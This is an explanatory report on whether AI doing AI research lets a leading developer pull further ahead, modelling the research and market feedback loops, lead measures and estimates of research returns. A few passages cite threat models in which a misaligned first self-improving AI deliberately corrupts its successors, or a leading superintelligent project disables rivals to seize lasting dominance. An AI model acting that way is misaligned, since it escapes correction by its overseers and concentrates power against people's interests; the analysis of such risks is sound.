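# Whether increasing returns make an early AI capability lead self-reinforcing

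## The question and the two kinds of increasing returns

AI companies now use their AI systems to help build the next ones, for example by writing code and running experiments. Better AI can then speed up the development of even better AI. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and most writing on it is about how fast AI as a whole might advance. A narrower question is whether the leading developer gets further ahead when AI does the research.

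Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another. In January the leader trains an AI system that can do the work of its human researchers, and hands the research over to it. The follower does the same in July. By then the leader has had six months of research done by AI. If progress kept speeding up over those months, the leader's AI is ahead of the follower's by a far wider margin in July than in January, but if the easy discoveries ran out by spring, the leader is only somewhat further along.

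No developer has yet handed all of its AI research and development over to AI, though the share is rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The share of its research and development that AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that, for this 26%, Claude can carry out most of a given task from a general instruction while people still supervise. The evaluation nonprofit METR then studied Anthropic closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3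 to 3 times, and thought AI research labour probably explained most of the increase.

The answer affects whether a late starter can catch up. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The leader could also be an AI system acting on its own. Ord points out that if the first system able to run its own research has goals its makers did not intend, it could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A correction might then have to come from a later project whose AI is better aligned, meaning its goals are closer to what people wanted. If early leads reinforce themselves, that project may arrive too late however good its system is. If early leads shrink, a developer can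 spend some months on safety and still influence the outcome.

### Returns in research and returns in markets

In this report, "increasing returns" means that being ahead makes the next step forward easier. A leader in AI can get this advantage in two ways, which people often treat as the same.

Increasing returns can arise in research, where better AI finds improvements to AI faster, and in markets, where a better product brings in customers whose money and data help improve it further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows both as loops in a diagram of the inputs and outputs of AI development. The research loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. The market loop runs from more capable AI to higher output, which can mean the revenue of a single firm, then to more computing hardware and data,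 and back to more capable AI.

The research loop can run without sales, because a developer could keep its best model in-house and use it only to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI improves at a narrow set of skills, such as optimising training algorithms, but not at the broader work customers pay for. Only the narrow skills feed back into research, so software progress would accelerate even though revenue did not.

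The market loop can run even if a developer's model is useless for AI research, as long as the model sells well. Revenue buys more chips, the chips train a bigger model with the same algorithms, and the bigger model sells better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this loop accelerates by itself if the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% gain in capability, multiplied by the percentage rise in capability from 1% more training hardware and data, exceeds one. They assume that hardware and data build up in proportion to revenue. In a hypothetical case where a 1% better model brings in 1.5% more revenue, and 1% more hardware and data make the model 0.4% better, the product is 0.6, so the loop adds to growth but cannot keep it accelerating alone.

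The loops help each other, since revenue also buys the hardware on which AI researchers run, but they work at very different speeds. A developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The loops also affect the follower differently. When a customer switches to the leader, the follower loses revenue. The economist W. Brian Arthur's model of lock-in covers this kind of competition, in which a small early advantage can determine which technology a market adopts. The leader's research discoveries don't take anything from the follower, who may even learn from them.

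### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for the research loop. It tracks one quantity, A, which here stands for software quality: how much AI capability a fixed stock of computing hardware yields. A rises as algorithms, data and training methods improve. If the same chips do twice as much useful work as they did last year, A has doubled. The second quantity is E, the research effort going into software. The speed at which A rises, written dA/dt, is then

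dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that sets the units. The two Greek exponents carry the argument.

λ (lambda) measures the returns to simultaneous effort. It is the percentage rise in the speed of research when effort rises by 1%. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually they don't, because two teams chase the same idea, or because one experiment has to wait for the result of another. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and it takes four times as many to double it.

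β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or in the economists' phrase, how quickly researchers fish out the pond. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate, the percentage by which software improves per month:

growth rate of A = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A now appears with a negative exponent. If effort is constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves when β is 1. When β is below 1, past progress still makes absolute gains larger, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

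The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that more research labour would make the economy grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them. In the revised model, research still drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population, and therefore the supply of researchers, grows. Computer chips are the usual example. According to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

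So far the researchers are people, and their number does not depend on A. Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much hardware there is to run it and on how much work each unit of hardware can do. Writing C for compute, the hardware available, this gives E = C × A. Put that into the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Software quality now both enlarges the research workforce, an effect captured by the exponent λ, and uses up the easy ideas, an effect captured by the exponent β. With compute fixed, each improvement raises the growth rate if λ exceeds β and lowers it if β exceeds λ. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, so the dividing line is r = 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though these are very uncertain.

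Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, and after another doubling, four. The model assumes that researchers working in parallel don't make each other less productive (no "stepping on toes"), so λ is 1. The only thing that varies is how many papers the next doubling takes.

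| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and r is about 0.63. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and r is about 1.7. If the number of papers needed had exactly doubled each time, every doubling would have taken two months.

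The second case is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, with no extra hardware. Cunningham and colleagues use the broader term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Under their test, this happens if the contributions of every route by which better software speeds the discovery of better software add up to more than one. In the equation above, the direct route contributes 1−β and the route through AI researchers contributes λ, so the condition reduces to λ > β.

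Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly the pace changes. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7%. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

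Taken literally, the equation implies that A reaches infinity on a definite date (month eight in the toy model) whenever r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that the equation describes A's growth for some period and then stops applying.

Another problem with E = C × A is that it treats software that is twice as good as equivalent to twice as many workers, but a thousand competent researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name for what the equation describes, and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Forethought addresses the problem by counting a gain in ability as a doubling when it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the algebra intact but requires measuring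 cognitive output.

The papers use r for two different quantities. Forethought uses it for λ/β, which is what r means from here on, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the speed equation, 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Forethought's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they are always on the same side of 1, but their sizes are not comparable.

If the two developers have equal compute and neither learns from the other, the one with better software also improves faster in percentage terms when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the follower improves faster because it still has easier discoveries ahead of it.

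### Where the question came from

The idea of the loop is much older than the equation for it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object to "unquestionably" because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the explosion. In the terms used above, Good gave a sound argument that E depends on A but did not argue that λ is larger than β.

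In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that America and Russia might build the first two such machines. Good wanted there to be only one in the end, under the United Nations, fearing that several would come into conflict. Good guessed, however, that the American and Russian machines would hold a summit and decide to join together. The essay does not consider that one of them might pull ahead of the other.

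*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) centers on that possibility. Where Good wrote "unquestionably", Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are on cognitive reinvestment, in which an AI system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron led. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reactor's k differs from r in one respect. A reactor with k above 1 grows at a constant percentage rate, as software does when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, software's percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

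Yudkowsky then asked why, if knowledge has increasing returns, the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the runner-up. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, pulled away from chimpanzees because human innovations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the subject online in 2008, and a key point of dispute was which of these cases AI development resembles. Yudkowsky leaned towards the chimpanzee case and sketched a scenario in which a lead of seven days grows into a technological gulf, mainly because he expected very high returns. If one discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no runner-up would happen to make the same discovery in those five seconds. That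 is hard to dispute, but the argument only works at the extreme. If the process takes months, what the follower can copy in that time matters a great deal.

Knowing r would therefore not be enough to predict what happens to the developers six months apart. The first step is to choose a measure of the lead, because a lead counted in months and a lead counted in software quality need not grow or shrink together. The next steps are to work out the gap between developers who share nothing and to examine the evidence on λ and β. The report then adds the factors that the equation omits, one at a time: the limits set by compute, development time and ceilings on software; what followers learn from the leader; money; and how leaders and followers respond strategically to all of these. It ends by comparing the results with how leads in AI have actually behaved.

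## Measuring the lead, and the gap between developers who share nothing

In the example of the two developers who automate their research six months apart, the leader's software may be two or three times as good as the follower's when the follower automates in July. A year later, the lag can still be exactly six months while that ratio has grown to five or shrunk almost to one. Whether the leader has pulled ahead therefore depends on whether one measures the lead by time or by the ratio of software quality.

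The effect of the research loop alone can be seen in a case where both developers have the same growth equation, the same fixed amount of compute, and no spillovers. A spillover is progress by one developer that raises another's capability or research speed, for instance through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs. No real pair of developers is like this, but comparison with this case makes any effect of copying, money or unequal compute easier to see.

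### Why the calendar lag never changes

With AI doing all the research and compute fixed, the speed of progress depends only on A, the software quality a developer has already reached. A follower six months behind therefore improves as fast as the leader did at the same level, and takes the same time to reach the next one. On a graph, the follower's curve is the leader's curve moved six months to the right. The calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, stays at six months however fast or slow progress becomes.

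The argument holds for any value of r and any form of the equation in which each developer's progress depends on its own software, by the same rule for both. A ceiling on software or a minimum time for training a new model would not change the lag if it were the same for both developers.

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world, even if AI progress sped up over years rather than days. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument, which had treated a lead in undisclosed ideas as the same thing as a lead in time. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leading one has more ideas to build on and adds new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares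 the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" with the same problem. Its proponents expect that once AI can do most or all AI research, the pace of progress will depend only on how good the best available AI is at that research. They infer that any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", making even a small lead unbeatable. But if the pace depends only on how good a developer's AI is, the follower repeats the leader's path and the gap in time stays the same. Other gaps may grow or shrink depending on the returns to research, which the inference leaves out.

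### When the other gaps widen

Because the follower repeats the leader's path, the gap between them is always the progress the leader made in the last six months. The conditions for the other two measures follow almost directly from this.

The ratio gap is the leader's software quality divided by the follower's. It equals the factor by which the leader improved over the last six months. If r is above 1, percentage growth speeds up, so the ratio gap widens. If r is exactly 1, the gap stays constant. If r is below 1, it shrinks towards 1 but never reaches it, so the follower gets closer without catching up.

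The absolute gap is the leader's software quality minus the follower's, which equals the amount the leader added in the last six months. This gap widens if dA/dt rises, even if the percentage growth rate falls. Since dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), the absolute gap widens if β is smaller than λ+1, whereas the ratio gap widens if β is smaller than λ. When β is between λ and λ+1, the leader pulls further ahead in absolute terms while the follower catches up in percentage terms.

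Solving the growth equation gives the size of the ratio gap after t months:

ratio gap = ((T − t + L) / (T − t))^(1/(λ−β)), with T = D / (1 − 2^(β−λ))

L is the calendar lag in months and D is how long the leader's next doubling of software quality will take. When r is above 1, T is the month in which the leader's software would become infinite under the equation. When r is below 1, T is negative and there is no such month. (At r = 1 the formula breaks down, but the ratio gap is then simply 2^(L/D) for ever.)

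Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of uncertain estimates from three areas of AI research. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months. A λ above 1 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. For comparison, the table also halves λ to 0.70 and leaves everything else unchanged. T is 19.0 months when λ is 1.40 and −18.8 months when it is 0.70. For example, the table's entry of 4.9 for month 12 with λ = 1.40 is (19 − 12 + 6) / (19 − 12), or 1.86, raised to the power 1/0.39. The absolute gaps are in multiples of the leader's software quality today.

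| Months from now | Calendar lag (months) | Ratio gap, r = 1.39 | Absolute gap, r = 1.39 | Ratio gap, r = 0.69 | Absolute gap, r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 6 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 6 | 35 | 313 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 6 | no value after month 19 | no value after month 19 | 1.3 | 23 |

The ratio gap starts out larger in the case with lower returns. The gap is the progress the leader made over the past six months. Both cases have the same next doubling time, but when r is below 1 the leader's progress has been slowing down, so it must have been faster over those six months.

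With r at 0.69, the leader's advantage grows in absolute terms but shrinks in relative terms. Over five years, the absolute gap in software quality grows more than thirtyfold, while the follower's quality rises from 29% to 77% of the leader's.

These numbers illustrate the equation and are not forecasts. The figure for month 17 is especially unreliable because the equation reaches infinity two months later. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates a single developer with a similar equation, warns that its exact figures are "obviously not to be trusted".

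Forethought also measures progress in years at the recent pace, which makes the ratio gap easy to confuse with the lead in calendar time. In the table, a ratio gap of 35 is a little over five doublings, which would take 23 months at the recent pace of 4.5 months each. So in month 17 the leader is six months ahead by the calendar and nearly two years ahead at that pace. Someone who describes an AI developer as "two years ahead" could mean either.

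### A speed-up that reaches one developer first

Ord's remark that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind is consistent with a constant lag, because Ord keeps the few months fixed and lets the difference in capability grow. The remark also depends less on r than one might expect. A large gap can open even in a case Ord considers elsewhere, where AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that a decade of progress takes a year.

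Suppose both developers' software doubles once a year before they automate research. A six-month lag is then a ratio gap of 1.4. The leader automates, and its software now doubles about every five weeks. The follower takes six months to reach the level at which the leader automated. In that time the leader's software doubles five times, making it 32 times as good as the follower's. The follower then speeds up as well, and the ratio gap stays at 32. Progress is exponential both before and after automation, and the gap widened only because the leader made the one jump in speed first.

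If both developers get the speed-up on the same day, perhaps because another company starts selling the AI that does the research, the ratio gap stays at 1.4. But at the new pace the follower needs only 18 days to reach the level the leader had on the day of the change, and from then on the calendar lag is 18 days. Kokotajlo similarly argues that if everyone innovates ten times faster, staying the same number of years ahead takes ten times as many undisclosed ideas.

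A general acceleration in AI therefore doesn't show that leads are growing. If each developer's acceleration comes from its own systems reaching a certain level, the lag stays the same and the ratio gap grows sharply. If the acceleration reaches everyone on the same date, the ratio gap stays the same and the lag shrinks sharply. Ord's remark applies when the leader doesn't share its best AI researchers, which in this case are software.

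### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

So far A has meant the useful work that a fixed stock of hardware can do. Most published measures of AI capability lack such a clear meaning, and the gap between the same two systems can grow on one scale while staying constant on another.

Ord illustrates this with chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which researchers define so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3 to 1. If two chess programs rated 2,800 and 2,600 improve to 3,200 and 3,000, the gap is still 200 points and the odds are still about 3 to 1. But both programs are now ten times as strong, so the difference in strength between them is also ten times as large.

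Ord himself uses the example to discuss progress over time. Chess AI has improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which people sometimes contrast with exponential progress elsewhere, but the same record is exponential when measured in strength. Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale. This matters a good deal for leads, because the ratio between two developers on the same path widens exactly when growth is faster than exponential.

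Scores with a maximum can hide a lead. Suppose the leader's AI completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly and the follower's completes 99%, so the leader's fails once in a thousand tasks and the follower's once in a hundred. Later, the rates rise to 99.99% and 99.9%. The leader's AI still goes ten times as long between failures, but its advantage in accuracy has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. Ord similarly observes that time between failures can grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

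*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) says that the level of technology "has no natural units", so data can determine ratios such as λ/β but not β on its own. If one researcher measures software quality by A and another by A squared, λ and β are both half as large on the squared scale, and r is the same. The two researchers will agree on whether the ratio gap is widening but not on its size, since the 4.9 in the table becomes 24 on the squared scale.

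Even this mild change of scale can reverse the trend in the absolute gap. In the case with r = 0.69, the gap in A grows from 0.7 to 23 over five years, but the gap in the fourth root of A shrinks from 0.27 to 0.20. A growing absolute gap therefore means very little unless people care about the unit itself. The calendar lag is the same on any scale that ranks systems in the same order, because the dates don't change.

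One reason to prefer A itself is that we can use it to work out how many AI researchers a developer can run on its hardware. That works only if a single number can describe the AI. Chan and colleagues call it frustrating that nobody knows how A should weigh efficiency, which lets a developer run more copies of its AI, against capability, which lets the AI do things it couldn't do before. Tadepalli separates the two and finds that they are poor substitutes. Suppose AI can do half of all AI research tasks and people have to do the rest. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well one task can stand in for another, research output can be at most about six times what the human researchers would produce alone, no matter how efficiently the AI runs. A developer whose AI is ten times as efficient as a rival's could have almost no lead in research if both are near that limit. And if one developer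 is ahead on efficiency and the other on capability, there is no single ratio gap to report.

### Which lead matters for what

For selling AI, rank and dates matter more than ratios. A customer who always wants the best model will stay with the leader, because without spillovers the follower never overtakes. A customer who needs help with bookkeeping only wants a model that is good enough at it. For six months only the leader can serve that customer, but then the follower's model can do the job too, and a ratio gap of 35 gives the leader no further advantage.

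The ratio gap is the natural measure for research speed because, with equal compute, it equals the ratio of the two AI workforces. In month 12 of the example with r = 1.39, the leader has the equivalent of 4.9 times as many AI researchers as the follower. Its software improves nine times as fast in absolute terms and nearly twice as fast in percentage terms. With r = 0.69, the leader has twice the follower's workforce, but its software improves only about 80% as fast in percentage terms.

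Military and cyber advantage is harder to assign to one measure. If a state needs a particular capability, such as a reliable way into a rival's networks, the calendar lag is how long it alone has that capability. How much it can do in that time depends on the difference in capability. Kokotajlo conjectured that as technology speeds up, the lead in years needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion. A lead of 30 years was plausibly enough during and after the industrial revolution, so if AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast, 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. On this view, a constant six-month lag becomes more dangerous as progress accelerates. When a commenter asked whether the advantage might come from the lead in ideas instead, Kokotajlo replied "maybe" and conceded that the model was crude. The answer probably also varies by field. Chan and colleagues point out that where defence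 has the advantage over attack, better capabilities could even make relations between rivals more stable.

The calendar lag limits how long a developer can pause for safety work and still be ahead. How much of its capability lead it would lose depends on r. If the leader in the table stops for two months at the start, its lag is four months from then on. With r = 1.39, its ratio gap in month 17 is about 6 instead of 35. With r = 0.69, it is 1.5 instead of 1.8. The leader is still ahead in both cases, but the same pause shrinks its lead much more under strongly increasing returns, so a company that expects them has more reason to resist a pause.

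### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judges whether the leading AI project could become dominant by comparing its lead over the next project with the length of the takeoff, which is the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. To see what leads are typical, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher. The runner-up arrived between one month and sixty months after the winner. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will be in takeoff at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. If its length is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

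A follower can be far behind the leader even when their projects overlap. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) writes that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year and the follower starts six months after the leader. An AI takes nine months to reach the point where its own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, when the follower is only six months into its takeoff. The follower begins rapid self-improvement in month 15 and reaches superintelligence in month 18.

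The lag in this example is six months at every stage, so the argument is consistent with the constant-lag result. It also depends on something like that result, because a lag observed before takeoff is a guide to the lag during takeoff only if it doesn't shrink in between. But if software stops improving at the level the leader reached in month 12, the follower catches up in month 18. A six-month monopoly on superintelligence is a great deal of power, and Bostrom's leader makes it permanent by using those months to disable the competing projects. Without that step, the lead would end. *The polarity problem*, a later draft about whether one AI system would come to dominate, includes this step. It compares how quickly the first power-seeking system gains power with the lag before others follow, because the first would presumably use its power to hold the others back.

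The historical lags are less reliable evidence than the reasoning. Bostrom notes that the runner-up often had help from spies and public information, and that knowing a device is possible encourages others to build it. Projects that shared nothing would presumably have been further apart than these lags.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a section he contributed to Grace's summary. He argued that the leader has to outdo everyone else combined, not just the next project. A small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world unless its technology makes up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive, and thought this conceivable but unlikely.

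The growth equation shows roughly what that requires, if we treat the rest of the world as a follower six months behind with equal compute and use software quality as a stand-in for productivity. With r = 1.39, the equation gives infinite software quality in month 19. The ratio gap reaches 10,000 only five days before that, when the leader's software has already improved nearly 180,000-fold. By the same arithmetic, a developer with a budget of $100 billion would need a ratio gap of only 100, and would reach it about a month earlier. With r = 0.69, the ratio gap starts at 3.5 and only falls, so neither developer ever reaches the gap it needs.

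## Estimating the returns to AI research

In the last section's example, the leader's software was 35 times as good as the follower's by month 17 under one value of λ and less than twice as good under another. Nobody can observe λ or β directly, so researchers infer the ratio of the two, r, from history. They estimate how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved, then find the value of r that makes the growth equation fit both.

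### Getting r from two growth rates

The usual measure of software progress is training efficiency. If developers can train a model to last year's standard with a third of the compute, training efficiency has tripled. Research effort is harder to measure, so most studies use the number of researchers or of people publishing papers as a proxy.

The calculation is simplest when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. More research effort pushes that rate up, with strength λ, and the shortage of easy ideas pushes it down, with strength β. If the rate stays the same, the two must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

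r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

with both growth rates in logarithms. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 2 is 0.69, so r is about 1.6, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.6 times for each doubling of researchers. A steady history like this determines only the ratio, not λ and β separately.

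### From chess programs to language models

*Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a central estimate of 0.83 for r in computer chess, where the data are unusually good because Elo ratings show how strong the programs were each year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with the toy model, compared how often software doubled in several domains with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Forethought's later simulation uses a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision.

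Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. As Chan and colleagues explain, they used the number of people who had published papers in each area as a proxy for research labour. These areas have only an average rate of progress rather than a yearly series, so the fit relies on prior assumptions. The table combines figures from Chan and colleagues with a comparison by Tadepalli, who also calculated the chess range from a reported standard error of 0.15.

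| Study | Area | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought's simulation | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

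Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for language models, the area closest to today's leading AI systems, is entirely above 1. Chess has the best data and is the only area with a central value below 1, so it's hard to say which of these two results deserves more weight.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values used for the r = 1.39 case in the last section. They then ask how long it would take for progress to become ten times as fast. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when software is about 360 times as good as at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenfold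 speed-up takes about 17 months.

The 17-month estimate assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that r doesn't fall and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the two exponents, λ and β, which the data determine poorly. If both are half as large, r is unchanged and the model still matches the steady historical record, but the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months.

### Which way the errors run

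Counting authors can bias the estimate of r in either direction. Leaving out people whose work contributed, or including people whose work didn't, matters only if their numbers grew at a different rate from the rest. Suppose language models became three times as efficient each year while the number of authors in the field grew by 80% a year. Then r would be 1.9. But if the wider group whose ideas contributed to language models grew by 120% a year, r would be only 1.4.

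The most obvious omission is research done in other fields. Language models rely on residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and came from computer vision, but a count of language researchers omits the people who developed them. Counts of staff at AI companies likewise omit academics. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company staff, so including it would lower the growth of measured effort and raise the estimate of r.

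The growth of compute probably makes r look too high. Developers improved their software during years in which they also trained on far more hardware, and some of the improvements only help much at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that annual progress in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) is 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, those rates imply r values of 0.83 and 0.37. A developer that automated its research without adding compute might still have an r above the lower figure, because it would keep its existing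 hardware.

Most studies measure how much compute developers need to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much compute each one uses. Nobody knows whether research has similar returns for training efficiency and operating efficiency. Tadepalli uses an estimate of operating efficiency based on the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding hardware improvements, efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing by the growth of staff at AI companies would give an r of 1.36, but the estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period. Tadepalli therefore pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers r to 1.07.

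Leaving out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, makes estimates of r too low. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A study of pretraining alone would have found almost no progress between them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold annual progress for pretraining alone and up to 10-fold for everything developers do. With effort tripling each year, the 3-fold estimate gives an r of 1 and the 10-fold estimate gives an r of 2.1.

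These errors are as large as the differences between the published estimates, and some raise the estimate of r while others lower it. An r somewhat above 1 is a reasonable central guess for AI software, but a value of 0.7 would not be surprising.

These estimates are also hard to apply to a lead, because they describe whole fields, in which everyone's effort grew together and everyone could read the results. A leader that automates its research multiplies only its own effort. Suppose everyone's research effort rises by 1%, and a share s of the resulting speed-up at the leader comes from the leader's own work. If only the leader's effort rises, its r is s times the field's r. With a field-wide r of 1.39, s must be above 72% for the leader's r to exceed 1. To apply to a lead, an estimate would have to come from inside one developer and count separately what that developer took from others,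 and no published estimate does this.

### How strong the loop is today

All of this concerns a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. When AI does only part of the research, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by less than 1%. Call the actual percentage x. Their test from the first section still applies: the direct route contributes 1−β, but the route through AI researchers contributes λx instead of λ, and the sum has to exceed one. The condition becomes

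r × x > 1

With research fully automated, x is 1 and the condition is the familiar r > 1. Before that, a high r is not enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate x in two steps, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one scale. They first estimate how much software has to improve to raise a model's score by one point. Assuming that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability in the same way, they infer from Epoch's data that a point corresponds to software roughly 15% better. The second step is to estimate how much one extra point raises the productivity of AI research. They set r at 1 because training efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, which means a point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep up the pace of software progress. In their example, Claude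 Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet that threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

The current figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over all 16 points would have required about a ninefold gain.

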